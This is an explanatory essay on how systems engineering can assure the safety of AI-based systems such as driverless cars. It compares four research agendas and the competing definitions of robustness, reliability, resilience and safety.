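# Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Systems with Systems Engineering: What Research Is Needed

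## What is systems engineering, and why does AI make its safety work harder?

Systems engineering is the discipline of turning people's needs into a working system and looking after that system throughout its life. Systems engineers write requirements, choose an architecture, join the parts, check the result and plan for the system's retirement. Safety has long been part of the job, and some industries have very good safety records. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

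The methods behind that record suit parts whose makers specify the behaviour in advance and can explain it afterwards. An AI-based system is a system of software, and often of hardware and people, in which at least one component uses AI. That component often gets its behaviour from training on data, so its makers may have neither a full specification of that behaviour nor a full explanation of it. Several groups have proposed research to address this problem, but understanding their proposals requires knowing how systems engineering is ordinarily done.

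### From stakeholder needs to retirement

A driverless car is carrying passengers through a city. Its cameras send images to a neural network, which is software trained on example pictures instead of programmed rule by rule. The network is meant to locate any pedestrians in each image. Other software then determines whether one of them is in the car's path or about to step into it, and if so commands the brakes. If the software misses someone, there is no human driver to step in. Engineers call each occasion when a safety function has to act a "demand". Here, a demand arises whenever somebody steps in front of the car.

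The standard framework for building such a system is *Systems and software engineering* (2023), published jointly by three standards bodies as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. It covers a system's whole life, from conception through development, production, use and support to retirement, and has fourteen technical processes. The car's maker begins by analysing what the service is for and what its stakeholders need. Stakeholders include passengers, regulators and anyone else the system affects for better or worse, such as pedestrians. Engineers translate these needs into requirements, which state each need with its constraints and conditions. They settle the architecture and then the detailed design, analysing the options as they go. They then build the parts, integrate them, verify the result, move the car into service and validate it. Operation, maintenance and disposal follow.

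The maker also has to state the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, such as particular streets, kinds of weather and a range of speeds.

In a real project, teams repeat the processes, run them in parallel and apply them again to each smaller part of the system. Safety-critical projects have traditionally arranged this work as a V. Engineers work down the left side from requirements to the design of individual parts. They then work up the right side, testing the parts, the assemblies and finally the whole system, each against the matching level on the left. The aim is to find mistakes early, because they cost far more to fix later.

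Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements. Snoderly and Faisandier, in *System Verification*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), describe it as comparing an expected result with the one obtained, usually with a yes-or-no answer. They justify the effort on the grounds that, even in the best case, a person trained in a specific operation makes one to three errors an hour. Validation checks whether the requirements serve the real need. One of the definitions in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* ties it to the system's intended use "in the intended operational environment", and the answer may require a value judgement.

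For example, the car's maker might require the network to detect a standing adult at a set distance in daylight, and the network might pass every test of that requirement. The car could still be unsuitable for a street where children run out between parked vans at dusk. Validation should reveal this problem, which verification against the daylight requirement would miss.

### Hazard, risk and safety assurance

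In safety engineering, harm usually means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. Habli (2024) notes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that people discussing AI also use the word for discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. The narrower meaning is enough for discussing the car.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under certain conditions in the environment. For the car, one hazard is moving towards a person in its path without slowing down. Whether harm follows depends partly on things outside the car, such as whether the person jumps clear. A missed detection can cause this hazard but is not itself a hazard, since missing a pedestrian who is standing well back on the pavement endangers nobody. The term is also used more loosely. Habli's own example of a hazard is the misclassification of a "slow down" sign in fog, which under a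 stricter definition would be a cause of a hazard.

Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so it covers both rare reactor meltdowns and common car crashes. No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable, and a system counts as safe when its risk falls below that level. The level depends on context. The National Academies point out that society tolerates a different risk from a passenger aircraft than from the same aircraft in military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than anyone would today. Habli goes further and calls risk itself a social construct, because uncertainties such as the origin of the training data or the habits of users are hard to measure. Engineers can estimate how often a car will hit someone, but they have no special authority to decide how often is acceptable. Habli wants the people exposed to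 the risk, or representatives they trust, to share in that decision.

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, since certainty is rarely possible. Engineers often present the grounds for that confidence in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. The car's safety case would have to combine test results for the network with evidence about the brakes and assumptions about the streets. Because the argument is written down, an outsider can examine whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the assumptions hold.

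### Why safety belongs to the whole system

A system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Reliability is the probability that something performs as required for a given time under stated conditions. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on software and safety for nearly 40 years, uses a gun to show how this differs from safety. A gun fired in a large deserted area, pointing away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe. The same gun fired in a crowded shopping mall is just as reliable, but it is unsafe because people are nearby.

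The Ariane 4 rocket flew safely with guidance software that engineers later reused in the Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Snoderly and Faisandier allow evidence from a similar element to support a new one only if the new operating environment is identical or less demanding, which guards against failures like this one.

Accidents can also happen when every part is working correctly. Leveson explains this with a control loop, in which a controller, human or computer, has a model of the process it controls. The controller compares the model with its goals, issues commands, and uses sensor feedback to update the model. If the model is wrong, the controller can issue a command that would be right in a different situation. In the driverless car, the network's output is a large part of the model. If that output omits a pedestrian, the braking software works as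 designed but doesn't brake for them.

Leveson also makes a much stronger claim in her *Communications of the ACM* column, that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The claim rests on her own reading of accident reports, and the word "complete" makes it hard to refute, since an investigator can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented the accident. But the pattern she describes is real, and one well-documented car crash fits it closely.

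On 7 May 2016 a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, nine above the limit, and the impact sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, published the official account, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver aids. One held the car's speed and following distance and another steered it within its lane, but the driver was still responsible for watching the road.

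Investigators found no mechanical failure. Collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither activated. Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not a truck crossing the car's path, and the recorded data contained no sign that the car had detected the truck. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had already examined the crash in an investigation that covered 43,781 Teslas. It identified no defect in the design or performance of either system, according to its closing summary, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). None of the companies it contacted had designed emergency braking for crossing-path collisions in cars up to model year 2016.

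The driver was part of the system too. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car sensed his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them, but a touch on the wheel restarted the warning sequence. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software did not enforce this. It would have allowed speeds of up to 90 miles per hour on a road with intersections and private driveways.

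The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It could not establish why the car driver was inattentive, but it named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because it let him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against. It recommended that manufacturers limit the use of such systems to the conditions they were built for. Tesla had by then shortened the permitted hands-off time, but drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were adequate.

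The findings of "no defect" and "contributing factor" are compatible. NHTSA found that the systems performed as Tesla had designed them, while the NTSB considered how a design with those limits worked with an actual driver on an actual road. This is close to the difference between verification and validation. Holmes and Kannan, in *A Systems Engineering Perspective on Safety of AI-based Systems*, use the crash as their example of undesired emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from the interactions of a system's parts and surroundings rather than from any part alone. The crash is weaker evidence about machine learning in particular, because the NTSB's findings concern what Tesla had designed the car to detect and how the car supervised its driver. Those findings would still hold if programmers had written all the vision software by hand.

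### What changes when a component learns

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. To train the pedestrian network, people first collect many street images and label where the pedestrians are. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm feeds in the images, compares the network's outputs with the labels and computes a loss, a score for errors such as missing a person or placing one in the wrong spot. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times.

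The loss rarely reaches zero. Even if it did, the network could still get the next image wrong after release. Statistical theorems can limit the error on new data, but the National Academies observe that these theorems depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice. The usual assumption is that the new data come from the same source as the training data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector was trained only on images from summer afternoons. In November, when the sun is low and people wear long coats and carry umbrellas, it may detect pedestrians less reliably even though nothing in it has broken.

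The gaps in the training data are hard to list and fill. Every image differs so much from every other, pixel by pixel, that it is unclear what it would mean for a dataset to cover a street. Many teams also train on data gathered for another purpose. Existing methods have difficulty telling whether a new image resembles the training data, so the network may produce an answer for an unfamiliar scene without marking it as a guess. Engineers accept these problems because learned components let machines work in what the National Academies call open worlds, places such as city streets that nobody has fully mapped or modelled.

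Learned components strain four assumptions behind the older safety methods. One is that a written specification exists. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, and Habli calls the resulting gap between what people intend and what they manage to specify "under-specificity."

A careful reviewer can also inspect the logic of ordinary code and may spot a missing case. But the parameters of a large network are so hard to interpret that, according to the National Academies, nobody can find coverage gaps by looking through them.

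Safety engineers also assume that behaviour stays stable after release. When a system meets something new, the committee prefers to record it and retrain the network, but the retrained network may behave differently from the one they tested. Even if the maker doesn't change the network, the streets it operates on still change.

The last assumption is that engineers can check parts separately and add up the results. Leveson's *Communications of the ACM* column rejects this even for conventional systems, and a component that normally makes occasional errors adds to the difficulty. If the pedestrian network misses somebody in one image and finds them in the next, the miss may be harmless. Several misses in a row may leave the car no room to stop, yet the network's average detection score can be the same in both cases.

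## What research has been proposed, and where do the proposals disagree?

Four groups have published detailed research agendas for AI-based systems: two engineers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, a committee of the US National Academies, two specialists in critical software, and a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense. They agree that learned components strain older safety methods, but disagree about how much of systems engineering has to change and whether engineers should try to make the learned component trustworthy or build a system that is safe without trusting it. In Germany, the SafeTRANS industry network and Fraunhofer's DynaSoS project have also produced agendas. DynaSoS deals with separate systems that link up and rearrange themselves while running.

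### A call for new foundations

Reginald Holmes and Hanumanthrao Kannan ask for the most sweeping change. Holmes was a doctoral student at Huntsville and Kannan an assistant professor there when they presented their slides. They spoke on 28 September 2023 at a workshop in Washington run by the US Army and the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university-based centre that does research for the Department of Defense (SERC, *AI4SE & SE4AI Agenda*, 2023).

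Holmes and Kannan argue that standard life-cycle processes, such as those in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, suit systems that are complicated but predictable. In a complex system, the parts interact to produce behaviour that engineers did not foresee, and prediction gets worse as the system grows. AI adds components that nobody can see into, learning that continues after release, inputs that attackers can manipulate, and failures that spread from one system to the next. Holmes and Kannan conclude that research must "establish new foundations for systems engineering" and propose four questions.

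They ask what benefits and risks emergent behaviour brings and how engineers can identify and manage it. They would start from systems theory and complexity theory and use agent-based modelling. In these simulations, many simple actors, such as cars and pedestrians, each follow their own rules while researchers watch for patterns nobody programmed. They suggest using two existing simulation packages, NetLogo and AnyLogic, and flagging anomalies with machine learning.

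Holmes and Kannan also want a single framework for assessing robustness, reliability and resilience together, since they regard all three as contributing to safety. It would draw on established methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, which identifies how each part could fail and what would follow, and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They would use commercial reliability software along with SysML and AADL, two languages for describing a system's parts and connections. As a first step, they break safe driving into layers of smaller objectives, such as recognising pedestrians in time, and mark which of the three qualities each objective would improve.

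Their other two questions concern ethics and regulation. On ethics, they ask how fairness, privacy, accountability and bias affect safety. They propose ethical impact assessments and fairness audits, supported by existing fairness toolkits and drawing on game theory, formal logic and moral philosophy. On regulation, they would use legal databases and compliance software to compare the rules in different industries, assess their effects and recommend ways to harmonise them.

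The slides propose a research plan and report no experiments. The plan is more conservative than the call for new foundations suggests. It includes failure mode analysis and fault trees, which safety engineers have used for decades. Both methods start from failures, which makes them an odd choice for researchers who worry mainly about harm from interactions between working parts. The three works that Holmes and Kannan cite for the shortcomings of systems engineering date from 2008 to 2015 and are about complex systems in general. Their definition of an AI-based system also covers programs that follow hand-written rules. The argument therefore supports claims about complex systems better than claims about machine learning.

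A second set of slides, *Navigating Uncertainty* by Holmes and Kannan (2024), appears to continue the project. It combines systems theory with set theory and an extended version of their three-part scheme, now called "R3+". One of its examples is an incident in which human interference stalled a dozen Cruise robotaxis and jammed traffic.

### Making the learned component fit for safety work

The National Academies committee confined its agenda to physical systems with machine learning inside them, such as vehicles and robots. It found that integrating these components safely requires "a new engineering discipline that draws from ML and systems engineering". Machine learning researchers would have to think about whole systems, and safety engineers would have to accept the peculiarities of learned components. The committee then numbered ten research gaps:

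1. Tools for specifying what training data a component needs and for collecting it.
2. Benchmark datasets and learning tasks for safety-critical systems.
3. Learning algorithms and theory that deal with separate scenarios.
4. Practical ways to prevent, or at least detect, the learning of relationships that are not causal.
5. Methods of explaining predictions that work at scale.
6. A general way to represent uncertainty about complex predictions.
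7. A general way to calibrate that uncertainty, so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy.
8. Verification methods that work on larger networks, or new approaches to verification.
9. Ways to evaluate a whole application for reliability, robustness and resilience throughout its life.
10. Metrics and guardrails for particular tasks and operating scenarios.

The benchmark proposal is the clearest example of how the committee would join the two fields. Researchers usually score a network by its average accuracy on one fixed dataset. The committee would instead divide the task into scenarios and assign a number to the severity of the possible harm in each. Training would then have to keep the risk (severity multiplied by probability) below a set limit across a range of possible mixes of scenarios.

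Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 10,000 in daylight and 1 in 100 at dusk, and the misses are equally dangerous. In a city where 1 per cent of demands on the detector come at dusk, it misses about 2 people in 10,000 overall. In a city where 20 per cent come at dusk, the same network misses about 21 in 10,000. If the limit is 5 in 10,000, the detector is acceptable in the first city but not in the second, and its average score from the first city would not reveal this.

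A network that must stay below the limit under every mix may be so conservative that it performs badly. The committee therefore wants algorithms that adapt in real time, for instance by switching between several models. This would improve performance but make assurance harder, because engineers would have to justify confidence in the switching as well as in each model.

The committee is also concerned about shortcuts. A detector might learn to associate people with zebra crossings, and then miss someone who crosses elsewhere. If engineers anticipate a shortcut, they can add training images that break the association. To find shortcuts they didn't anticipate, they can use methods that highlight the part of an image that led to an output, or that trace the output to particular training examples. The committee compares these methods to debuggers, which help software engineers find faults, and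 says they take just as much labour.

On uncertainty, the committee starts with an existing technique, conformal prediction, which can make an image classifier output a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent. But a driverless car has to predict the paths of all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it, and engineers have no general way to express how uncertain such a prediction is, so they calibrate complex predictions case by case. However, the car can observe within seconds where everyone went, and could use this to correct its confidence estimates while driving.

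The committee is least optimistic about strict verification, which means proving properties of a network mathematically. Researchers compare verification methods on small image collections, which leaves the methods "orders of magnitude behind" the networks used for perception. The committee also considers it infeasible to scale existing methods to foundation models, the very large networks behind chatbots. Hardly anyone has started evaluating whole applications. Most research tests the model alone, under expected conditions.

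Seven of the ten gaps concern the learned component and its data. The list does not include better hazard analysis or architectures that keep a system safe when the learned component fails, although the committee does ask for guardrails. These omissions are strange because the committee urges machine learning researchers to take a broader view of the system.

### Assurance without trusting the component

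*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) sets out an agenda centred on the omitted topics. Robin Bloomfield works at City, University of London, and John Rushby at SRI, a US research institute. They cover a wider range of systems than the National Academies, from driverless cars to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which people can use in many ways the developer did not specify. They also discuss hypothetical machines with general intelligence.

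Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of justifying confidence in an AI-based system. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing and restrictions on its behaviour. Developers who take the dependability perspective assume that the component will sometimes fail and base their confidence on simpler parts that check it. Most real projects would fall between the two. Bloomfield and Rushby work near the dependability end and invite others to explore the rest of the range.

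Bloomfield and Rushby's reason is that critical systems require very high confidence, typically that they will fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish this, they argue, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts work, which is not possible with learned components. Engineers have long faced a similar problem when critical systems include bought-in software, or software of unknown origin, whose workings they cannot vouch for. Bloomfield and Rushby describe their methods as very similar to those developed for such software.

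They consider four research topics urgent, starting with hazard analysis. AI can cause new kinds of harm, including harm that builds up slowly, and can become more involved in people's lives than its designers expected. As evidence, they cite work by Jatho and colleagues with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Jatho's team applied it to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. This is only two cases, and since an existing method found the hazards, they are as much a reason to use STPA more widely as to invent a replacement.

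Bloomfield and Rushby also want layered architectures with runtime monitors, which they call guards. These are separate mechanisms that check a component during operation and can override it. A monitor might itself use some AI and have a simpler monitor behind it, and so on down to a last layer of conventional software that engineers fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose research on how to recover after a failure, because they doubt that monitors alone can protect a system in a complicated environment.

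This leads to a difficulty that they think researchers have neglected. A monitor that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, and it may need its own neural network to do so. They therefore call for research on assured perception. The monitor's picture of the street need not be detailed, but it must be accurate enough to support a simple decision such as braking.

Their remaining topic, the furthest from engineering practice, is the processes behind emergent behaviour, language, intelligence and human cooperation. They doubt that anyone can assure more general forms of AI without understanding these processes. They offer no method for studying them comparable to the monitors, and it is hard to say what result would count as success. By contrast, they also ask researchers to build examples of assured perception and layered monitors and evaluate them in theory and practice,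 which is among the easiest requests in these agendas to check.

### A roadmap for defence and industry

SERC has been revising its roadmap since 2020. Its history appears in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering*, the June 2026 issue of a magazine from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's professional body. At a planning workshop in January 2019, INCOSE members separated two subjects that people often confuse. "AI4SE" means using AI to do systems engineering, such as drafting requirements. "SE4AI", the part that matters for safety, means using systems engineering to build and assure systems that contain AI.

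The first roadmap covered both, along with the training of engineers. *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap* (McDermott, 2024) presents the third version, which sorts the topics by maturity, from those already handed over to practitioners to those that still need research. For SE4AI, McDermott, SERC's chief technology officer, added an emphasis on resilience when failures occur, users' trust, architectures for long-term use, and testing that "does not end until the system retires". He also wants places where researchers can test people and AI together.

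SERC's annual workshops with the Army feed into the roadmap. Almost 200 people attended the 2023 workshop, where Holmes and Kannan spoke. SERC's *AI4SE 2023 Report* (2025) lists the research recommended there, including better ways to find vulnerabilities, checks on the quality of training data and measures of trust. It also recommends work on targeting and on countering others' autonomous systems, which reflects the military sponsor. SERC's report on the sixth workshop (2025) calls for layered safeguards, tests that search for conditions in which a safety assumption fails, and formal qualification of agents that go on learning. The organisers produced this report partly with Google's Gemini, so it is better evidence of what participants discussed than of what they prioritised.

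The latest restatement is an article in the June 2026 magazine by Zoe Szajnfarber, Tom McDermott and Valerie Sitterle. For SE4AI, Szajnfarber and colleagues ask for:

- tools that show when a system in use needs re-engineering;
- design patterns that allow for later change;
- systems engineering principles that fit new forms of AI, including generative AI;
- tests that take account of how a system changes once varied users and operators work with it.

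They also describe AI4SE and SE4AI as contributing to each other. Engineers could use generative AI to produce far more test cases than people could write, and automate the testing. This could help them test systems for open environments such as streets. The results could also be misleading, because an AI model that writes the tests may have the same blind spots as the component under test.

In *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration*, Bank, Herber and Bradley (2026) tried to survey this community's output systematically. They read the field's core papers and divided its history into a foundational phase, an applied phase and a phase dominated by large language models. Separately, they compared how human raters and six AI models judged the relevance of 1,712 articles from INCOSE's magazine and 889 SERC publications. Their abstract reports five critical research gaps but does not name them.

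If people and AI models agree about which papers are relevant, that supports the review's selection of papers, but it doesn't show which gaps matter most for safety. All 2,601 items come from two closely connected publishers, so a topic missing from them may be well covered elsewhere, for example at machine learning conferences. Bank also contributed to the June 2026 magazine. Bank and colleagues have released the ratings and a web application so others can compare their own judgements.

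### Where the agendas overlap

The table compares the four agendas. A dash means the theme is not among a group's stated research priorities, though the group may mention it elsewhere.

| Theme | Holmes and Kannan | National Academies | Bloomfield and Rushby | SERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and resilience | Joint assessment framework | Evaluation of whole applications | Recovery after failure | Resilience of AI systems |
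| Hazards and risk | Established failure analyses | Benchmarks based on risk | New hazard analyses | Risk analysis over the life cycle |
| Assurance during operation | – | Evaluation throughout life | Continuing assurance | Testing until retirement |
| Emergent behaviour | Simulation and management | – | Underlying mechanisms | Interactions of people and AI |
| Architecture | – | Guardrails only | Layered runtime monitors | New design patterns |
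| Training data | – | Requirements and collection | – | Collection and governance |
| Ethics | Link between ethics and safety | – | – | Ethical frameworks |
| Harmonised regulation | Comparison of existing rules | – | – | – |
| Learning algorithms and theory | – | Scenario-based learning | – | – |
| Proofs about larger networks | – | Scaling and new approaches | – | – |
| Assured perception for monitors | – | – | Accurate, simple world models | – |
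| Training of engineers | – | – | – | Skills for the whole workforce |

All four groups want research on robustness, resilience and risk. Three make assurance during operation a priority. The fourth group, Holmes and Kannan, mentions continuous monitoring as a need but does not include it in its four questions. These shared concerns go against the common practice of judging a learned component by its average accuracy before release.

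The themes that only one group raises mostly reflect that group's background. Machine learning experts would naturally think of learning theory, and a centre that trains defence engineers would think of the workforce. Assured perception is an exception because, although only Bloomfield and Rushby list it as a separate topic, any group that wants a runtime monitor in a driverless car will face the problem.

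### New foundations or supplements?

The disagreement about foundations also appears in the wider literature. The 2024 survey *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models* found that some researchers want more systems engineering in AI projects, while others say systems engineering itself should evolve. John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York hold that existing safety methods should be supplemented rather than replaced. Szajnfarber and colleagues report that many systems engineers are more sceptical and consider the concerns about AI's new risks "overblown, or more precisely misdirected".

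The sceptics note that aerospace and defence systems have for decades contained algorithms that make decisions in ways engineers cannot fully predict. Systems engineers still had to ensure that these systems did what people intended and did not fail catastrophically. McDermott gives the example of a 1990s combat aircraft whose software combined sensor data to detect another aircraft beyond the pilot's sight, identify its type, calculate the engagement and signal when the pilot should shoot.

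This example shows that the problem of trusting a machine's judgement is old, but not that the old methods can assure a learned component. Unpredictability is only part of the difficulty. A pedestrian-detection network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same image, but engineers lack a full specification and an understanding of the network. The combat pilot also had to fire the weapon, whereas a driverless car has no driver to make the final decision.

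Szajnfarber and colleagues distinguish purpose-built systems, such as drones, from generative AI tools. Developers of a purpose-built system may freeze the learned component's parameters before delivery. Engineers might then be able to run acceptance tests much as they do for conventional systems, although design and monitoring would still differ. Physics also tends to dampen erratic behaviour in these systems, and usually only trained operators control them. Generative AI tools have neither protection, and people with all levels of experience use them directly.

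The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit a driverless taxi well. A car's momentum can limit the effect of one wrong output, but not of a run of missed detections. Trained operators also don't control everything that affects the car, as the stalled Cruise taxis in Holmes and Kannan's later slides illustrate. In the same issue of the magazine, Megan Clifford's history of the SERC workshops calls traditional verification and validation insufficient for AI-enabled systems that learn, behave probabilistically or operate in changing surroundings. Szajnfarber and colleagues acknowledge that frozen components are fragile when the context changes. "Misdirected" is easier to defend than "overblown", the other word they report.

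The argument for new foundations has weaknesses too. Holmes and Kannan give no example of existing methods failing after being properly applied to a learned component. The 2016 Tesla crash is not an example, because the findings about it did not depend on machine learning. The better evidence comes from the National Academies and from Bloomfield and Rushby, who explain why engineers cannot specify, inspect or prove enough about a large network. But neither group wants to discard the older discipline. The National Academies' "new engineering discipline" is a merger of two existing ones, and Bloomfield and Rushby keep the traditional standard of proof but move the burden of meeting it to other parts of the system.

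The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either side draws. Engineers lack a detailed understanding of the learned component, which would normally be one of their main sources of confidence, so for now they have to find that confidence elsewhere. Whether supplementary methods are enough depends largely on whether a conventional component can check the learned one.

A monitor can sometimes rely on conventional equipment alone. To keep a drone inside a permitted area, for example, it needs only the drone's position, which such equipment can supply. Bloomfield and Rushby think that conventional mechanisms can also provide crude but moderately safe emergency braking in a car. But a monitor that has to recognise that a child is about to run out from between parked vans will probably need learned perception. Engineers would then have to assure that perception too, which requires the kind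 of research that the National Academies propose on data, uncertainty and unfamiliar conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and say that work from the trustworthiness perspective could usefully go into perception.

Many uses of AI do not need the level of assurance required of a flight control system, and for these a modest extension of current practice may be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but warn that it is hard to decide which parts of a full safety argument engineers can relax, and by how much. This is harder still for general-purpose models, because without knowing their final use, engineers cannot list all the hazards that the extension would have to cover.

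## Can safety, robustness, reliability and resilience be defined precisely?

All four research agendas call for work on robustness and resilience, but the groups behind them mean different things by these words. An engineer who reports that a car is robust may have tested it with a broken camera, in fog, or both. A safety case that relies on the word has to make clear which of these conditions were tested.

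### Two readings of the R3 concept

In 2019 Georges Zissis published a short column in *IEEE Industry Applications Magazine* on the "R3 concept" of reliability, robustness and resilience. Holmes and Kannan credit their 2023 definitions to this column, and the National Academies committee credits its own to the same column, but the two sets differ. In 2024 Holmes and Kannan presented another version of their definitions, written partly in mathematical symbols.

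| | Holmes and Kannan, 2023, after Zissis | National Academies, 2025, after Zissis | Holmes and Kannan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Probability of satisfactory performance for a given period under specified conditions | Good performance under controlled, expected conditions | Inputs consistently lead to correct outputs over time |
| Robustness | Continued functioning despite faults in parts | Good performance under off-nominal conditions | Functions keep performing as inputs and conditions vary |
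| Resilience | Withstanding a major disruption with acceptable degradation and recovering in good time | Performing or recovering under unexpected conditions | Quick return to a stable state after a disturbance |

The definitions conflict most over robustness. Suppose one car loses a camera and drives on using the others, while another car with perfect cameras drives into fog. Under the 2023 definition, robustness concerns the broken camera, whereas for the National Academies it concerns conditions such as the fog, which differ slightly from the training data. Holmes and Kannan use both meanings in 2023, since a later slide calls a system robust if it handles situations it was not trained for. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* lists three more definitions. The one from ISO/IEC/IEEE concerns invalid inputs and stressful environments and does not mention faulty parts.

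Some of this conflict depends on where engineers draw the system's boundary. A cracked camera lens is a faulty part if the system is the whole car, but an source of unusual inputs if the system is only the pedestrian-detection network. It is therefore reasonable to define robustness broadly as the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs, conditions or parts depart from what is expected. Anyone who uses the term then has to specify the system and the departure.

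*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) expresses this as a formula, P<sub>γ1</sub>(Y|X) = P<sub>γ2</sub>(Y|X). X is the input, Y is the output, and γ1 and γ2 are two named circumstances, such as two similar driving situations. The probability of each output, given the input, must be the same in both. The formula requires consistency but not correctness, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians in both situations could satisfy it.

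Resilience is also hard to define precisely. ISO/IEC's draft standard *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024) treats it as avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity, including faults inside the system. Fraunhofer's *The story of resilience, Part 1* instead relates resilience to changes in a system's surroundings and treats internal faults mainly as a matter of reliability.

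The National Academies distinguish resilience from robustness and reliability by whether engineers expected the condition. Snow in a southern city is therefore a matter of resilience until engineers anticipate it, and then a matter of robustness or reliability, even though the car and the weather are the same. Resilience is awkward to test because anyone who writes a test for a condition has already predicted it. The committee reports that machine learning researchers have left resilience "largely unaddressed".

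*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that some standards documents treat reliability and resilience as parts of robustness, and concludes that the relationship between the three is "still not fully understood". Reliability is the most settled term, because its usual engineering definition specifies a probability, a period and a set of conditions. But its usage still varies. Mesmer (2025) presented a review of 197 articles that define reliability, in fields as different as defence and theatre. The definitions fell into two main categories, one based on performance.

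### Safety as freedom from intolerable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for standards writers, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a bilingual paper on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", discusses this definition alongside ISO 21448. That standard covers road vehicles that create unreasonable risk without malfunctioning, through limited performance or foreseeable misuse. The 2016 Tesla crash fits this description well.

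The Royal Society (2026) defines safety quite differently, as the requirement that AI "should fulfil its functional requirements to operate reliably". This definition makes safety a kind of reliability, and a system could meet it while causing harm that its requirements do not cover.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns harm that the system does to its environment, from security, which concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao finds this distinction illuminating but incomplete, because one kind of harm can lead to the other. For example, an attacker could install a software update that changes how readily a car's perception system reacts, which would also undermine the safety argument.

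Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop did not settle on one concise definition of safety. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), a model that gives correct predictions for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. The detector that relies on zebra crossings would therefore be unsafe even if it has hurt nobody yet. Defining safety by risk covers this case without a separate rule about why a model's predictions are correct.

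### The formal definitions, symbol by symbol

Holmes and Kannan take their basic elements from systems theory and use set theory to write down how they relate. For a driverless car, the symbols work as follows:

- *SysSol*, the system solution, is what the engineers build, in this case the car.
- *E* is the set of external systems that the car interacts with, such as pedestrians and other vehicles.
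- *OpsCtx*, the operational context, is the setting in which they interact, such as a city's streets.
- *i(t)*, an input trajectory, is what a function receives over time, such as a stream of camera images.
- *o(t)*, an output trajectory, is what the function produces over time, such as a series of brake commands.
- *C* stands for conditions, such as rain.
- *f* is a function that turns inputs into outputs under those conditions, so *o(t) = f(i(t), C)*.
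- *SZ* is a state of the system, such as moving or stopped.
- *Oc* stands for outcomes, such as a passenger arriving or a pedestrian being hurt, and *Ocd* for the desired ones.

They connect reliability to the trajectories, resilience to the states, and safety to the outcomes. The plus sign in "R3+" stands for antifragility, a system's ability to improve through stress, which they connect to *SysSol* as a whole.

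The definition of robustness depends on whether the system is closed or open. A closed system has no external systems (*E = ∅*), and it is robust if each function keeps giving consistent outputs when its inputs, internal states or conditions vary. This resembles a bench test in which engineers replay recorded street images with added noise and check the brake commands. In an open system, the functions must still perform, but the car's interactions with *E* must also allow it to achieve *Ocd*. A car that passes the bench test can still fail on the street because people there react to what it does.

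The notation gives a closed system inputs, but if such a system interacts with nothing, those inputs have no source. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, define a system solution as something that transfers energy, matter or information across its boundary. By this definition, every system solution is open, and the closed case is at best a simplification for testing.

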